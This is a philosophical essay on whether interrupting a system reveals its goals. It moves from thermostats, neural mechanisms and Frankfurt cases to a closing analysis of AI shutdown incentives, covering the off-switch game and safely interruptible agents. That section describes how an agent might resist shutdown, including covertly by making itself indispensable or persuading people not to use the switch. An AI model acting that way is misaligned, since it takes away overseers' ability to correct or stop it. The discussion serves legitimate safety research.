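A power cut stops the heating, but it also stops the fridge and the lights. If Maya's heart stopped, she would stop making tea, but she would also stop talking and doing everything else. Her heart is a background condition for pursuing any goal, so stopping it can't show which goals she had. One precaution is to check what else the interruption stops.

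Mutual manipulability offers another. Stopping Maya's heart stops the tea-making, but starting or stopping the tea-making barely changes her heart, so her heart passes only half the test. But some genuine parts of mechanisms fail the test too. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that joins the two pedal cranks. Without the bracket, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle forward. Yet nobody can drive the bicycle forward by changing the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket. Craver and colleagues still count it as part of the mechanism, and say that passing the test is enough to show that a part belongs, but isn't necessary.

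The thermostat's set temperature is harder to classify. When somebody opens a window, the sensor's reading falls, the switch closes and the heater starts, but the set temperature stays at 20°C, because the thermostat must have a fixed value to return to. So the part that is most informative about the goal also fails half the test. Altering it has a different effect from altering the power supply. A somewhat weaker supply might warm the room more slowly, but the thermostat would still heat it to 20°C, whereas changing the set temperature changes the goal. Craver designed his test to find the working parts of a mechanism, and a goal may depend on a part that doesn't change while the others work.

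Backup parts cause the opposite problem, because removing one may change nothing even if it was contributing. Craver and colleagues point out that either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates unless the system is under real strain. Someone who measured only the patient's blood might conclude that the missing kidney had never done anything. An experimenter who silenced one side of a mouse's premotor cortex could similarly conclude, wrongly, that this side had played no part in the plan to lick.

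Removing both parts is the obvious remedy, but altering one can also work. Suppose a thermostat stores its set temperature of 20°C in two places and uses the average of the copies it finds. Erasing one copy has no effect, because the other is still 20°C. Changing one copy to 12°C instead brings the room to about 16°C, which shows that the thermostat was using that copy.

Couch's account of relevance, based on J. L. Mackie's theory of causation, also helps when a part has a backup. On this account, a part is relevant if it is a necessary member of some group of parts that together are enough for the behaviour, even if another group would also be enough. The left kidney qualifies because it and the other organs involved can regulate the blood without the right kidney, but those other organs can't do it without any kidney.

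### Can anyone interrupt only the whole?

The remaining problem is with the second half of Craver's test, in which an experimenter changes the behaviour of the whole to see what happens to a part. Craver took his standard for such experiments from James Woodward's theory of causation. Under this standard, to show that one thing affects another, an experimenter must change the first in a way that could affect the second only through the first. For example, if a power cut turns off the hall lamp and the flat gets cold, this does not show that the lamp heats the flat, because the power cut also turned off the heater.

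Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no experiment on a whole can meet this standard. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. The leaf folds when certain cells release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. An experimenter might touch the leaf to change the plant's behaviour and see what the potassium does. But the folding consists of what the parts do, so it can't change unless at least one of them changes. The touch therefore causes both the folding and the release of potassium, just as the power cut caused both the dark hall and the cold flat.

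If Baumgartner and Gebharter are right, nothing could pass Craver's test as he stated it, because its second half requires an impossible experiment. Most philosophers in this field reject the solution that wholes and their parts cause each other, since the folding would then be a cause of events that it includes. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead treat the difficulty as evidence that certain parts make up the whole. That may be the best explanation if changes to the whole always come with changes to those parts by a separate causal route.

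The same difficulty affects what people say about interrupted goals. If Maya's pouring consists partly of activity in her brain and arm, then when she faints, the stopping of that activity is part of the stopping of the pouring, even though it sounds like a separate event that caused her pursuit to end. That the two stop together is no evidence that the pursuit was *nothing more* than the mechanism, because they would also stop together if the pursuit depended on a plan, a standard of success and a cup in the right place as well.

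Craver and colleagues reply that experimenters don't need to act on the whole. They describe a behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output, and say that a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. Their example is a small worm, *C. elegans*, that backs away when something touches its head. An experimenter can do three things:

- **Activate the process:** tap the worm's head and check that a particular touch-sensitive neuron fires as the worm backs away.
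- **Block the part:** disable the neuron, tap the head again and see whether the worm still backs away normally.
- **Stimulate the part:** make the neuron fire without a tap and see whether the worm backs away.

Each of these experiments tests an ordinary causal claim about earlier and later stages, so nobody has to suppose that the whole worm's retreat causes the neuron to fire. Craver and colleagues add that the neuron's activity must match across the experiments. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, but forcing it to fire much faster than that can kill it. An experimenter who ignored the difference in firing rate might wrongly conclude that brushing a worm's head kills the neuron.

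In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that the new account turns explanation by parts into ordinary causal explanation, although Craver had set out to describe something different. They also object that it gives researchers no way to show that a part is irrelevant. Finally, they argue that tapping the worm changes only the input, whereas scientists want to explain how the output depends on the input. To change that dependence, an experimenter would have to do something like rewire the worm's brain.

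The distinction is useful for studying goals, whatever it means for neuroscience. Opening a window changes the thermostat's input, while lowering the set temperature from 20°C to 12°C changes how its output depends on that input, so a reading of 15°C no longer starts the heater. The thermostat's goal is reflected in that dependence. A list of every event between the cold air and the warm radiator could still leave out the goal, because the set temperature is not one of those events.

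### Parts that control other parts

In a 2018 paper, Jason Winning and William Bechtel offered a way to describe the difference between the roles of the heater and the set temperature. On their view, the structure of a mechanism constrains how energy flows through it, much as a pipe constrains the flow of water. A control mechanism changes some of these constraints in response to conditions it detects. The heater warms the flat, and the thermostat controls when the heater runs. In living things, controllers often act on other controllers, and there may be no single one that controls the rest.

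This helps explain why blocking the heater revealed so little about the goal. It also means that interrupting a controller doesn't necessarily stop anything. If the thermostat's switch sticks in the "on" position, the heater keeps running and the flat keeps getting hotter. An observer would be wrong to take this continued activity as a sign that the goal had survived.

A controller is not necessarily an agent. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, argues that an agent must have a perspective of its own, and treats this as more basic than having goals or intentions. Fairly simple biological mechanisms can have a perspective without having a mind, if they set their own standards for how things should work. Agency also requires control based on preferences, in which a system selects among alternative outcomes. Abel and colleagues also made agency relative to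 a point of view, but in their account an observer chooses it, while in Winning's it belongs to the system itself.

Blocking one route to a goal can reveal an agent's preferences. With its heater blocked, the thermostat can only keep calling for heat. If Maya's heating fails, she may put on a jumper, go to a friend's flat or decide that she would rather be cold than pay for a repair. Her choice shows how she ranks comfort, company and money. An anaesthetic would stop her from pursuing warmth much more thoroughly, but it wouldn't reveal these preferences.

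Some heating systems also choose, for instance by comparing gas and electricity prices and using whichever is cheaper. An engineer could find where such a system stores its ranking by altering the ranking and watching the choice change. That wouldn't show whether the ranking is a preference in Winning's sense, because the system may only be applying the household's standards, with no perspective from which cheap heat is better than expensive heat.

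Winning also separates inclinations from commitments, and tentatively suggests that people produce commitments using an internal model that imitates an inclination. If so, it might be possible to interrupt the model without affecting the inclinations. Maya might then still want tea whenever she saw the kettle, but no longer stick to her plan to make it once the phone had rung.

### Guidance from outside

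All these experiments look for the goal inside the system. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, argue that internal mechanisms are only part of the explanation. A sunflower has mechanisms that turn its head, but the information about where the sun is comes from sunlight. McShea and Babcock call the sunlight a field, a large structure that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. Similarly, the sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo, and the Milky Way helps a dung beetle roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it.

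Fields could explain both persistence and plasticity. Because the field is present wherever the beetle wanders, the beetle can use it to get back on course after a bump, and can start from anywhere within it. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) therefore proposes using fields alongside mechanisms to explain goal-directedness.

If they are right, something can interrupt a pursuit without interrupting the mechanism. When thick cloud hides the stars, every part of the beetle still works, but it has lost a guide it needs to stay on a straight line. By the definitions used so far, the cloud is only a disturbance, yet it can end the beetle's progress as surely as an injury would. Knowing what stops a pursuit therefore doesn't show where the goal is, or even that it is inside the system.

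The field can guide the beetle without supplying its goal. Suppose an experimenter hid the real sky and showed the beetle an artificial one rotated by 90 degrees. The beetle would presumably turn too, but it would still roll its ball in a straight line away from the pile. The stars help it keep a direction but don't give it a reason to leave. Similarly, two thermostats in one room can respond differently to the same air because one is set to 12°C and the other to 20°C. How a system responds to a field depends on the system, which is presumably why McShea and Babcock keep mechanisms in their account.

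The meaning of "outside" is also not always clear. As a fruit fly embryo develops, its cells secrete molecules that spread through it in gradients, which guide each cell according to its position. These gradients form a field that is outside any one cell but inside the embryo.

Human intentions raise the same question. McShea and Babcock describe someone who means to clear the pine cones from his front yard. His mind wanders while he puts on his shoes, he stops for a snack, and a text message calls him away to something more urgent, but he eventually goes out to clear them. The pine cones can't have been guiding him while he was in the kitchen. McShea and Babcock suggest that fields in the brain may be involved in such cases. Such a field would be outside the muscles it directs but inside the person, so an experimenter would have to look for it in his brain. Putting him to sleep would show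 very little, whereas altering the field and finding that he went out to rake leaves instead would be far more informative.

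## If a mechanism explains behaviour, is there still an agent?

Suppose neuroscientists found what in the man's brain kept him on course for the pine cones, and could explain every step he took from the kitchen to the yard. Such a complete explanation might show that his pursuit was only a mechanism running, which interrupting him could not show. According to premise 3 of the mechanism argument, he would then have no goal of his own, and it would be false that he went outside to clear the pine cones.

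### The man on the ladder

The philosopher Norman Malcolm defended something very close to premise 3. *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (Malcolm, 1968) describes a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof and he wants it back. Malcolm then imagines a future theory of the nervous system that can explain every human movement except those caused by outside forces. Under its laws, any organism with a certain structure will make a certain movement whenever it is in a certain neural state. The laws contain no reference to hats, wants or intentions.

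Everyday explanations rely on a different principle. If someone wants his hat and believes that he has to climb a ladder to get it, he will climb unless something stands in the way, such as a fear of heights. Malcolm thinks this is true because of what "want" means. If nothing at all stood in the man's way and he still stayed on the ground, he wasn't really after his hat. No discovery about the brain could refute this principle, but a discovery might show that it never applies to anyone. The argument goes roughly as follows:

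1. The neural theory gives sufficient conditions for the man's movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to climb.
3. So he did not climb because he wanted his hat.
4. The same goes for all human movements, so what people want and intend never affects what they do.
5. Wants and intentions that never affected anything would not be wants and intentions, so people have none.

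Malcolm stops short of concluding that people have no intentions. He points out that asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserts that mechanism is true of everyone provides a counterexample to it. Someone who says "I am unconscious" also refutes her own claim, but somebody else can consistently say that she is unconscious. Nobody can consistently assert universal mechanism, though Malcolm admits that this doesn't show it is false.

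The weak point is step 2. Malcolm supports it with an example in which a man turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric device opens the door. Turning the knob has no effect on the device, so the man does not open the door. Malcolm argues that if a neural mechanism fully explains why the man's hand turns, we should likewise stop saying that he moved it.

But the door would have opened even if the man had kept his hands in his pockets. If he had not intended to turn his hand, his brain would presumably have been in a different state, so the neural theory doesn't imply that his hand would still have turned. A sufficient cause can itself depend on something else. Closing a thermostat's switch is enough to start the heater, but the switch closes only when the room is cold.

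Malcolm anticipates one version of this reply, which identifies the intention with the neural state. He objects that it is meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain. He also rejects the idea that the neural state causes both the intention and the climbing, because the intention would then play no part in the climbing, and everyone could always do the opposite of what they intended. But the reply works without either theory, as long as the man's brain would have been different if his intention had been different. In a postscript, Malcolm concedes that he hasn't proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, and hopes that someone will offer a convincing defence of their compatibility.

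### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) attempts such a defence, and first explains why the opposite view is tempting. Suppose a man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, while someone else suspects that he has made a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech area of his brain, and we drop both explanations. Examples like this suggest that a mechanical explanation always rules out an explanation by reasons.

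Dennett thinks examples like the lesion that stops a man from saying "father" mislead because they are so simple. The lesion would stop him whatever he wanted to say. But if a physiologist wrote twenty volumes on how the man's brain controls his behaviour, it would not follow that the man had no reasons for what he said.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do, which he calls stances:

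- **The physical stance:** trace the electricity through the circuits using the laws of physics. This would take an enormous amount of work, but it is how we know that an unplugged computer won't move.
- **The design stance:** assume that the computer works as its designers intended, and predict its move from the program.
- **The intentional stance:** assume that the computer is more or less rational, and work out what a good move would be, given its information.

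Using one stance doesn't make the others false. To predict what a calculator will show for 18 × 6, we normally do the multiplication. If somebody has dropped it, we can't assume that its answers are right, so we have to look at the circuits, but we don't have to assume that its answers are wrong. The circuits may fully determine that it shows 108, and 108 is still the correct answer.

Dennett adds that people mostly use physical explanations when something has broken down, so they come to associate them with a failure of reason. This may partly explain the mechanism argument's appeal. An interruption makes observers take the physical stance, because they can't predict what an unplugged robot will do by asking what would be sensible for it to do.

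A more worrying thought is that people can argue with reasons but not with causes. Dennett answers that arguments are causes too, since they move air and eardrums and change the listener's brain. They differ from other causes in how they have their effect. If someone creeps up behind Maya and yells "flinch, please!", she will flinch, but not because she is granting a request. The shout bypasses the process by which she normally responds to what people say, as did the electrode that gave a patient an urge to lick his lips. The caller who told her that her father was in hospital changed her behaviour through that process.

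Malcolm concluded that a consistent believer in mechanism ought to keep silent. Dennett objects that following this advice would also be acting for a reason. He agrees that people cannot give up the intentional stance altogether, since they would have to give it up towards themselves. But that doesn't make mechanism false of people, because a person can be a mechanism whose behaviour also makes sense in the light of reasons.

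This answers the claim that the two explanations compete, but it doesn't fully answer Malcolm. Dennett's only test of the stance is whether it predicts well, so a realist could accept that it is useful for predicting both Maya and the chess computer, and still wonder whether wanting tea causes Maya to get out of her chair.

### Does the blue-minimizing robot have a goal?

The laser-firing robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is a much simpler machine, whose whole program fits in a paragraph. When a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot fires at the hologram every time and ignores the projector. When somebody fits its camera with a colour-inverting lens, it starts firing at yellow things and does nothing to prevent or correct this. Because of these failures, Alexander denies that the robot has a goal. He thinks the goal of destroying blue things belonged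 to whoever built it.

Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that this is like saying that the robot has no goal because it is made of atoms. He argued that a goal still exists once it has been explained, just as rainbows still exist now that optics explains them. He used "goal" to mean what a control system controls, much as Powers did. The robot's controlled variable is the number of blue objects, its reference value is zero, and it fires the laser whenever there are too many.

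The dispute was partly about the word "goal", by which Alexander meant something more demanding. He required a goal to stay the same when the context changes, so that a robot with the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from changing its program. When this difference became clear, he accepted that the robot has goals in a looser sense, and restated his claim to say that those goals are neither reflective nor independent of context.

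They also disagreed on the factual question of whether the robot controls the number of blue objects at all. Alexander pointed out that nothing in the program represents that number. Kennaway then said that the example was about as close to pure stimulus and response as its author could make it, and offered a thermostat as a clearer case of control.

The tricks don't settle this. A thermostat also keeps signalling for heat when its heater is blocked, and a lamp beside its sensor misleads it just as the lens misleads the robot. The stronger evidence against the robot's agency is that it has only one response. If the laser fails to destroy a blue box, the robot has no other way of getting rid of it. This limitation comes from the robot's particular program, and Kennaway was right that merely running a program shows nothing about whether the robot is an agent.

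Alexander also imagines giving the robot a side module with human intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but can't change its code. The module decides that its quest is to rid the world of blue, and is horrified to find itself shooting at yellow things. It is in the position Malcolm feared for the man on the ladder, because the laser would fire in the same way without its intentions. If Maya had not wanted tea, by contrast, she would have left the kettle alone. She and the robot are both mechanisms, so being a mechanism can't explain why the module's intentions have no effect.

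### Does a decision cause anything?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reopened Malcolm's question about the ladder in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. His best-known argument on the subject, the causal exclusion argument, doesn't need a finished neuroscience. Applied to Maya, it runs as follows:

1. Physical events have sufficient physical causes, so some neural state is sufficient for Maya's arm to lift the kettle.
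2. Her decision to make tea depends on that neural state, in the sense that the decision could not have been different without some physical difference. But the decision and the neural state are distinct.
3. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that depends on it also causes that effect.
4. Therefore her decision does not cause her arm to lift the kettle.

Kim's remedy was to give up the second part of step 2 and identify mental states with physical ones. Many philosophers resist this because different patterns of brain activity could amount to the same decision.

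List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject step 3 instead. On their account, a cause is something that makes a difference. A property F makes a difference to G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present when F is present and absent when F is absent.

Their simplest example comes from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red things sees a crimson target and pecks. The crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, but it didn't make the difference, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. It would not have pecked if the target had not been red. So the cause of the peck is better described as the more general property, red, even though the target was red only by being some particular shade.

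List and Menzies apply this to monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a brain area that encodes plans to reach, and a program used the recordings to predict the target correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing have the same average. If one exact sequence had not occurred, another with the same average would probably have replaced it, and the monkey would still have reached for the same target. If the monkey had not intended to reach for that target, it would not have done so. The monkey's intention, rather than the exact sequence of firing, therefore made the difference to what it did.

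The more general cause is not always the better one. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, the specific shade would have made the difference. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a decision or a precise neural state is the better cause.

One might object that an average firing rate is also a neural property and fits the reaching as well as the intention does. The example leaves open whether the intention is that average, as Kim might prefer. But if it is, the intention still causes the reach, so neither answer supports premise 3.

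Kim would instead object that a cause has to produce its effect, which takes more than a pattern of dependence, and that particular neurons make the muscles contract. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained this kind of production clearly. If it only means that the cause is sufficient under varied conditions, then a man's contraceptive pills produce his not getting pregnant. That example refutes one definition of production, not the idea itself. Still, someone who says that the man climbed because he wanted his hat means that his climbing depended on the want, not that the want produced the muscle contractions, and difference-making captures that dependence well.

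Baumgartner and Gebharter's difficulty about changing a whole without changing its parts also arises for intentions. Nobody can change an intention while holding fixed the neural state it depends on, so critics argue that intentions can never count as causes under interventionism, Woodward's theory of causation. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) answers that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what should be held fixed. For example, nobody can change a suitcase's total weight while holding fixed the weight of the case and everything in it, but the total still determines what the airport scale reads.

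Philosophers still disagree about the details. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks that interventionism is the right way to answer Kim but that Woodward, List and Menzies get distracted by the issue of how many neural states can realise one mental state. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still rank the exclusion argument among the most prominent objections to mental causation. But none of these replies rescues step 2 of Malcolm's argument, which requires that the man would have climbed the ladder even if he had not wanted his hat.

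### Does agency add anything to biology?

Biologists also argue about agency in organisms that may have no intentions. In 2022 Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh urged their colleagues to study biological agency, which they define as the capacity of living systems to regulate their own structures and activities in response to the conditions they meet. This capacity requires neither consciousness nor intention. They think the concept helps fill gaps in gene-centred explanations of, for instance, how organisms develop their traits.

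James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne replied in 2025 that biological agency is a concept without a research programme. They reject the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it, and argue that complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better than agency does. They also see no evidence that talk of agency helps anyone do better experiments.

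Some plants grow longer stems when their neighbours shade them. A supporter of the agency view might say such a plant is regulating its own growth to reach the light. A critic can describe the pigments that detect the shade and the hormones that lengthen the stem, and add that ancestors with this response left more offspring. If "to reach the light" is shorthand for all that, it doesn't name an extra cause. It could still be the better description for some purposes, as "red" was for the pigeon, because it also covers plants that respond through different chemistry. DiFrisco and Gawne's demand for better experiments is harder to meet, since biologists can investigate the pigments and hormones without calling the plant an agent.

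In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that organisms can be the source of their own actions without any conflict with science. He says their behaviour depends mainly on what things mean to them, and much less on the biochemical details that carry the meaning at a given moment. List and Menzies make a similar point about the monkey. But Potter argues that the evidence does not support the literal claim that organisms purposively control their own development. So agency may explain a fox's hunting well without explaining much about how the fox grew legs as an embryo.

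This dispute does not support premise 3 either. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that mechanisms can explain goal-directed activity, and one can accept that without denying that the activity is goal-directed.

### Why neural descriptions seem threatening

Many people who have never read Malcolm share his reaction. Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran tested this in 2007 by describing beings whose decisions were completely caused by earlier events. Some participants read that the causes were chemical reactions and neural processes, and others read that they were thoughts, desires and plans. People were more willing to credit the beings with free will and moral responsibility when the description was psychological, even though both versions were equally deterministic. They seem to have objected more to the mechanical vocabulary than to the determinism.

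Nahmias and Dylan Murray later proposed an explanation they called bypassing. Participants who denied that people in a deterministic world were free also tended to agree that what those people wanted had no effect on what they did. That doesn't follow from the description, which says only that decisions have causes. Malcolm makes the same mistake in step 2 of his argument.

David Rose and Shaun Nichols reanalysed the question in 2013 and argued that the influence runs the other way. They say people think a real decision can't be determined in advance, so they conclude that the beings in the story never decide anything, and only then agree that decisions have no effect. If so, these participants have a demanding idea of what a decision is and haven't simply misread the story.

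In 2014 Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter asked participants to consider future brain scanners that could predict everything a woman would decide. Most participants still thought that she acted of her own free will, except when the technology also allowed scientists to manipulate her decisions. This fits Dennett's distinction quite well, because her reasons still guide her decisions when scientists merely read her brain, whereas manipulation can bypass those reasons.

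### The intervener who never intervenes

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. He uses a case in which someone has the power to manipulate a decision but never uses it. Black wants Jones to steal a painting. Black has noticed that Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one way and never before he chooses the other, so he can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against stealing the painting, Black would manipulate his brain so that he decided to steal it. But Jones decides to steal it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

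Jones could not have avoided stealing the painting, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt's reason is that Black's readiness to intervene does not help explain what Jones did. He makes the same point about threats. Suppose a thief has already made up his mind when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he goes ahead. He is responsible for the theft if he acts on his original decision, but not if the threat so terrifies him that he forgets that decision and acts from fear alone. The threat is the same in both cases, but it explains what he does only in the second.

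The best-known objection is that Jones still has a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, and whether that sign occurs may depend on Jones. But if the sign is only a facial twitch, it is hard to believe that Jones is to blame for stealing a painting because he might have twitched. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* accepts that responsibility is compatible with determinism but argues that stories like this one are a bad way to defend that view. It claims that they should not change the mind of anyone who starts out believing that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

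Even if Frankfurt is right about Jones, that doesn't answer Malcolm. John Martin Fischer points out in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that one can agree with Frankfurt and still think determinism rules out responsibility. Black stays outside the chain of events leading to the theft, but Jones's neurons are part of it. We therefore have to look at the mechanism that actually produced Jones's decision to determine whether he is responsible.

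Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an account of that mechanism in their 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons. Suppose Maya has promised to meet a friend at the station but stays at home. To judge whether she is responsible, we keep her ordinary way of deciding fixed and imagine her having different reasons. She must be able to recognise a sensible range of reasons for going, such as that her friend is ill or has heavy luggage, and there must be at least one case in which she would act on a sufficient reason to go. The mechanism is her own if she has come to see herself as the source of the actions it produces and accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for them.

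An electrode would fail this test if it made Maya stay at home whatever had happened to her friend. The lesion in Dennett's example would also fail, because no reason could get the man to say "father". Ordinary deliberation passes, although it is just as much a mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza reject premise 3 because they hold that a person acts responsibly *through* a mechanism.

It is hard to say which mechanism to keep fixed. If we describe Maya's as "deliberation by a brain in exactly this state, facing exactly these reasons", there is nothing left to vary, and nobody would ever count as responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for choosing and assume that each case has a natural description. This is a gap in their account, but "ordinary deliberation" is a reasonable place to start, for the same reason that "red" was a better answer than "crimson" in the pigeon case.

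We also have to leave Black out when we test Jones. If Black stepped in, he would replace Jones's deliberation with a different mechanism, so we would learn nothing about the one Jones actually used. The same goes for an off switch that nobody touches. A tea robot with a switch on its back makes tea by the same process as one without, and an anaesthetist standing unnoticed in Maya's doorway doesn't affect her decision to pour the water. Being interruptible therefore doesn't by itself count against being an agent.

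This holds only while the switch or the anaesthetist does not affect what happens. If Maya looks up, sees a stranger with a syringe and puts down the kettle, the anaesthetist has changed her behaviour without touching her.

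## Does resisting interruption, or allowing it, show agency?

When Maya saw a stranger with a syringe in her doorway, she put down the kettle, and she might well lock the door next. The tea robot does nothing when somebody reaches for its plug. One might conclude that Maya has a goal and the robot doesn't, because anyone who really wants something will try to stop others from interfering. Alexander applied a similar test to the blue-minimizing robot.

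But Maya's goals also lead her to accept an anaesthetic when she needs an operation. So the argument is incomplete without an account of when a goal gives an agent a reason to resist.

### Why most goals favour staying on

The usual account doesn't assume a fear of death or an instinct for survival:

1. Most goals take time to reach, and the agent has to keep running until then.
2. Somebody may stop the agent, or change its goal, before it gets there.
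3. The less likely this is, the more of its goal the agent can expect to achieve.
4. So almost any goal gives an agent a reason to make being stopped less likely.

As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Clark (2026) turns this into a formula in *The Veto Variable*. Let X* be how much of its goal an agent expects to achieve if nobody ever stops it, v the probability that somebody does, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent can then expect to achieve X* − vL. Suppose the tea robot would certainly make one cup if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will unplug it before it pours. It can expect to make 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 cups. Anything that makes unplugging less likely raises the expected number of cups, and the same would be true if the robot were making paperclips.

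This affects what the robot does only if the robot can represent being stopped. The tea robot tracks the teabag and the water but has no information about plugs, so its failure to guard the plug doesn't show that it lacks a goal. Similarly, a person asleep during a gas leak doesn't open the window because they are unaware of the leak. Clark considers it an open question whether today's most advanced AI models represent shutdown as a loss.

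The agent must also expect that the interruption won't correct its errors. Suppose the tea robot picks up a cracked cup one time in five and can't see the crack. Left alone, it succeeds 80% of the time. If its owner pauses it whenever she sees a crack, swaps the cup and lets it continue, it succeeds every time. If she instead switches it off for good in one run out of ten, without looking at the cup, its success rate falls to 72%. The robot has the same goal in both cases and no doubt about it, but it has a reason to avoid her only in the second.

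Even an agent that meets both conditions may not resist. It might have no worthwhile way to resist, in which case Clark describes the value of avoiding a stop as a regret rather than an incentive. It might also resist in ways that nobody notices, by making itself indispensable or by persuading people never to use the switch. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the tendency to resist is strong. He argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival.

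Things without goals can also be hard to stop. If a manufacturer gives the tea robot a backup battery, it will keep going after someone unplugs it, but the battery doesn't give it a new goal. Resistance is better evidence of a goal when it depends on what stopping would prevent. If a robot guarded its plug until it had poured the tea and then let anyone unplug it, that would suggest both that it had a goal and that the goal was to pour the tea. A robot that guarded its plug at all times might have almost any goal, or just an instruction to guard its plug.

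### A robot that leaves its switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that has a goal and the power to disable its off switch, but does better by leaving the switch alone. The robot wants whatever is best for a particular human, though it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait, which gives her the chance to switch it off. Suppose that the planned action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

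- **Acting at once** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Waiting** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she knows whether the action is good and stops the robot only when it isn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to allow a shutdown by the difference between waiting and the better of the alternatives:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

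Here U is what the action is worth to her, E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. In this example Δ = 6 − 2 = 4, the expected harm she prevents.

The result depends on why the power goes off. Suppose waiting exposes the robot to a faulty fuse instead, which also cuts the power 40% of the time but is no more likely to when the action is bad. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot should act at once. Both the woman and the fuse stop the robot by cutting its power, but it has a reason to avoid only the fuse, because a stop by the woman is evidence that the action is bad.

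It also depends on how confident the robot is and how reliable she is:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she is never wrong | Waiting, if she is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, waiting for the person's decision is better than acting whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants. Not waiting isn't always a flaw in the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off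 switch.

The robots in the three rows have the same goal, and whether they allow a shutdown depends on how much they trust their own judgement compared with hers. A robot can start resisting shutdown because it has become overconfident, without any change in its goal, so resistance doesn't show whether a robot has a goal.

Even if the robot in this game took its goal from the woman, people also have goals of this kind. If a friend is cooking dinner for Maya and she tells him to stop because she is allergic to the prawns, he will stop at once, since he wanted to give her a dinner she could enjoy. It would be odd to conclude from this that he had no goal.

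### Two learners in a warehouse

The off-switch robot works out that it should allow a shutdown, but a simpler program might learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, somebody shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its average rewards will learn to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it, even though its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

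Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that give each action a score in each situation and adjust the score after every step. Both move the score towards the reward just received plus a fraction γ of the score of a next action:

- **Q-learning** uses the best next action available: r + γ × max Q(next situation, any action).
- **Sarsa** uses the next action that the robot actually takes: r + γ × Q(next situation, action taken).

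Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily taking over the robot's choice of action, so to the robot it looks as if it had chosen to go in and shut down. Suppose this happens while the robot is outside. With Q-learning, the robot still scores being outside by the best thing it could have done there, carrying a box for a reward of 1. Ignoring the walk and the factor γ, going out is worth 1 and sorting is worth 0.6, so it keeps going out. With Sarsa, it scores being outside by what it actually did, which was to carry a box half the time and shut down the other half. Going out is then worth 0.5, so it stays in.

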